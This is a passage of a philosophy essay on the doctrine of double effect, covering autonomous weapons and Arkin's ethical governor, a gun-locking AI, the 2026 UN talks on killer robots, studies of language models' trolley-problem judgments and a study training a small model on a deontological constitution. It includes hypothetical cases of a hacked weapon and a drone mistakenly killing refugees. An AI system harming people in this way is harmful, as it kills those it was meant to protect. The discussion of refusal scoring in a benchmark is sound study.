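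### The machine, the designer and the commander

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a munitions factory and kills the people next door, and nobody knows why it fired. If it was aiming at the factory, the deaths may be a side effect. If a fault or a hacker made it aim at the neighbours, the destruction of the factory was an accident. The results are the same either way, so defenders of the doctrine can't judge the attack until they know what the weapon was aiming at. Running it in a simulation with the neighbours' houses empty might help them find out.

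Even if the weapon did aim at the neighbours in Ward and colleagues' sense, its aim might not matter in the way a pilot's does. Nagel thought that evil ought to repel us, and Finnis that our choices shape who we are. A weapon that processes deaths as numbers does not recognise them as evil, and it has no character to corrupt. Some philosophers worry that if pushing a man off a footbridge is wrong because of the pusher's attitude, a robot without attitudes might do it permissibly, and people could make wrong acts permissible by delegating them to machines.

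This is easy to answer when someone puts the robot on the bridge so that it will push. That person intends the man to be hit, and the robot is part of her means, like the explorers' dynamite. The harder case is a robot that finds this solution by itself. Its designer wanted a machine that saves lives, and at most foresaw that it might do something like this. The push is a side effect of her plan, so for her the doctrine raises only questions of proportionality and minimisation, such as whether she tested for this behaviour and whether a simple rule could have prevented it. Quinn's objection, however, rests on the victim's rights, which gives designers a reason to forbid machines to use people's bodies, even if machines cannot themselves act wrongly.

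Like the carmaker, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon may decide what kind of target it should attack, but not which people will be standing nearby. Beckers and colleagues describe a drone that must decide whether to bomb a camp of rebels who are about to massacre the refugees in a camp close by. The drone attacks to protect the refugees, but it mistakes their camp for the rebels' and kills them all. Nobody intended to kill refugees, so the strike does not violate the condition about intention. Beckers and colleagues think the drone harmed the refugees even though the rebels would have killed them anyway. The main moral question is how certain the drone had to be before it fired, and a person set that standard.

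### Weapons with rules inside

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed building such standards into military robots. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he described an "ethical governor", a component between the part of the robot that proposes an attack and its weapons. It blocks any attack that breaks a rule drawn from the laws of war or the robot's orders. If the attack passes, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce it. If it can't get the harm below what the target's importance justifies, it blocks the attack.

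The governor applies a proportionality condition and a minimisation condition, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's program lacks, but it doesn't examine anyone's intentions. Arkin also argued that a robot can take risks to identify its target that a soldier might not, because it has no life to protect. This would meet Walzer's demand with little risk to soldiers. But the governor's decisions depend on its estimates of who is in a building and on how many deaths a target is worth, which experts disagree about.

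*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) suggests using the doctrine to control weapons held by people, through an AI system that locks a gun unless using it would be permissible. In one simulation, the system locks an attacker's rifle. In another, it leaves police officers' guns working because the doctrine permits killing the attacker to save four of the officers. The proofs took less than a second and three seconds, respectively.

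In practice the system would have to know what the person holding the gun intends, which an attacker has good reason to hide. The police case is also complicated, because the officers stop the attacker by shooting him, and on many accounts that makes his injury a means. Under the deletion test his injury is a side effect, since the officers would be safe if he weren't there, but the test gives the same result for the man stuck in the cave. Aquinas answered more directly that officers of the law may intend to kill for the common good.

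On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties, agreed in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons by 2028. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and the agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text.

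The doctrine gives one reason, though not a decisive one, to keep weapons under human control, as many campaigners want. If a person has to approve each target, there is someone whose aims we can examine and who had to consider whether the deaths were justified. But a person can approve targets with little thought, as officers reportedly did when they rushed through Lavender's targets.

### What language models say about the cases

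A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, including a great deal of philosophy, and is not given a causal diagram or a value for γ. Researchers can ask it about the trolley cases as they would ask a person.

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models, each with and without extended reasoning before it answers. On the footbridge case, the models disagreed about both the verdict and the kind of moral theory behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered that the push was not permissible because, unlike redirecting an existing threat, it "uses them as a mere means to an end". In the lever case, Qwen3.5 approved of killing one to save five simply because doing so minimised the loss of life.

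Claude's answer combines Quinn's point about using people with Thomson's about redirecting threats, and these can support different verdicts, as they do in the loop case. In the human data, most people condemn the push, but few can explain the difference between a means and a side effect. A model can explain it easily because its training text includes explanations of it. So a model's good explanation is weak evidence that the distinction produced its verdict. We would learn more from unfamiliar cases in which only the victim's role changes.

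Many studies contrast personal harm, like a push, with impersonal harm, like flipping a switch, rather than intended with foreseen harm. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses dilemmas of both kinds to compare single models with groups of models that discuss a dilemma together, and finds the groups more willing to accept harm for the greater good. As the human experiments showed, the personal/impersonal contrast mixes physical contact with the use of a victim as a means. The researchers also expected models to be especially sensitive to personal harm because of their safety training, which would be a third explanation for condemning the push. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models that take in pictures as well as text, treats personal force and intended harm as separate variables, as Greene and colleagues did with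 people. Any test of whether models follow the doctrine needs to separate the two.

Researchers can also give a model the rules and see whether it follows them. One prompt in *CORDA* (2026), a set of tests for moral reasoning, presents the footbridge case with a ranked list of rules. The highest forbids direct physical harm to humans, and a lower one tells the model to minimise the number of people harmed. A model that follows the list won't push. But *CORDA* counts a refusal to answer as choosing the default outcome, which here is letting the trolley go on. A model that refused to discuss the case would therefore get the same result as one that applied the rules correctly. The rule against "direct physical harm" also differs from the doctrine, since someone could harm a person directly without intending to.

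### Training a model on the doctrine

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, trained a small model on a written constitution that includes the doctrine. They started with a version of Mistral 7B that would help with almost anything and wrote four lists of ten principles for it. One list was consequentialist, one was based on virtue, one required the model to serve humans, and one was deontological, meaning that it put duties and prohibitions before results. Under Article V of the deontological list, intending harm as a means or an end is impermissible, but harm foreseen as a side effect is "potentially permissible".

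For each list, a larger model criticised the small model's answers to harmful requests and rewrote them to fit the principles. The researchers then trained the small model on 500 of these rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. Before training, more than 90% of its answers to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe. Training on a single kind of harmful request, such as harassment, also made it much safer on other kinds. Even in the least successful of these narrowly trained models, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points.

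The models also picked up some of the moral outlook of the lists they were trained on. The researchers asked them whether they would endorse 360 statements typical of different moral views. Models trained on the deontological list agreed with deontological statements far more than the consequentialist models did, and agreed least with utilitarian ones. This happened even though the training answers were about things like ruining a colleague's reputation, where every sensible moral theory gives the same advice.

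For the same reason, it is poor evidence that the models learned Article V. A model can refuse to help with harassment without distinguishing a means from a side effect. One sample statement on the test concerns doing one's duty "without consideration for what the consequences may be", but the doctrine's proportionality condition requires people to consider consequences. Article V leaves that condition out. The list is also unclear about whether its prohibitions are absolute, since Article I rules out justifying a violation by its benefits but Article X allows exceptions in catastrophes.

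A direct test would be to give the trained models pairs of stories like those Cushman and colleagues gave to people. If the deontological model distinguished more sharply between the stories in each pair than the consequentialist model did, including in stories unlike trolley problems, that would be some evidence that a model can learn the distinction from a written principle.
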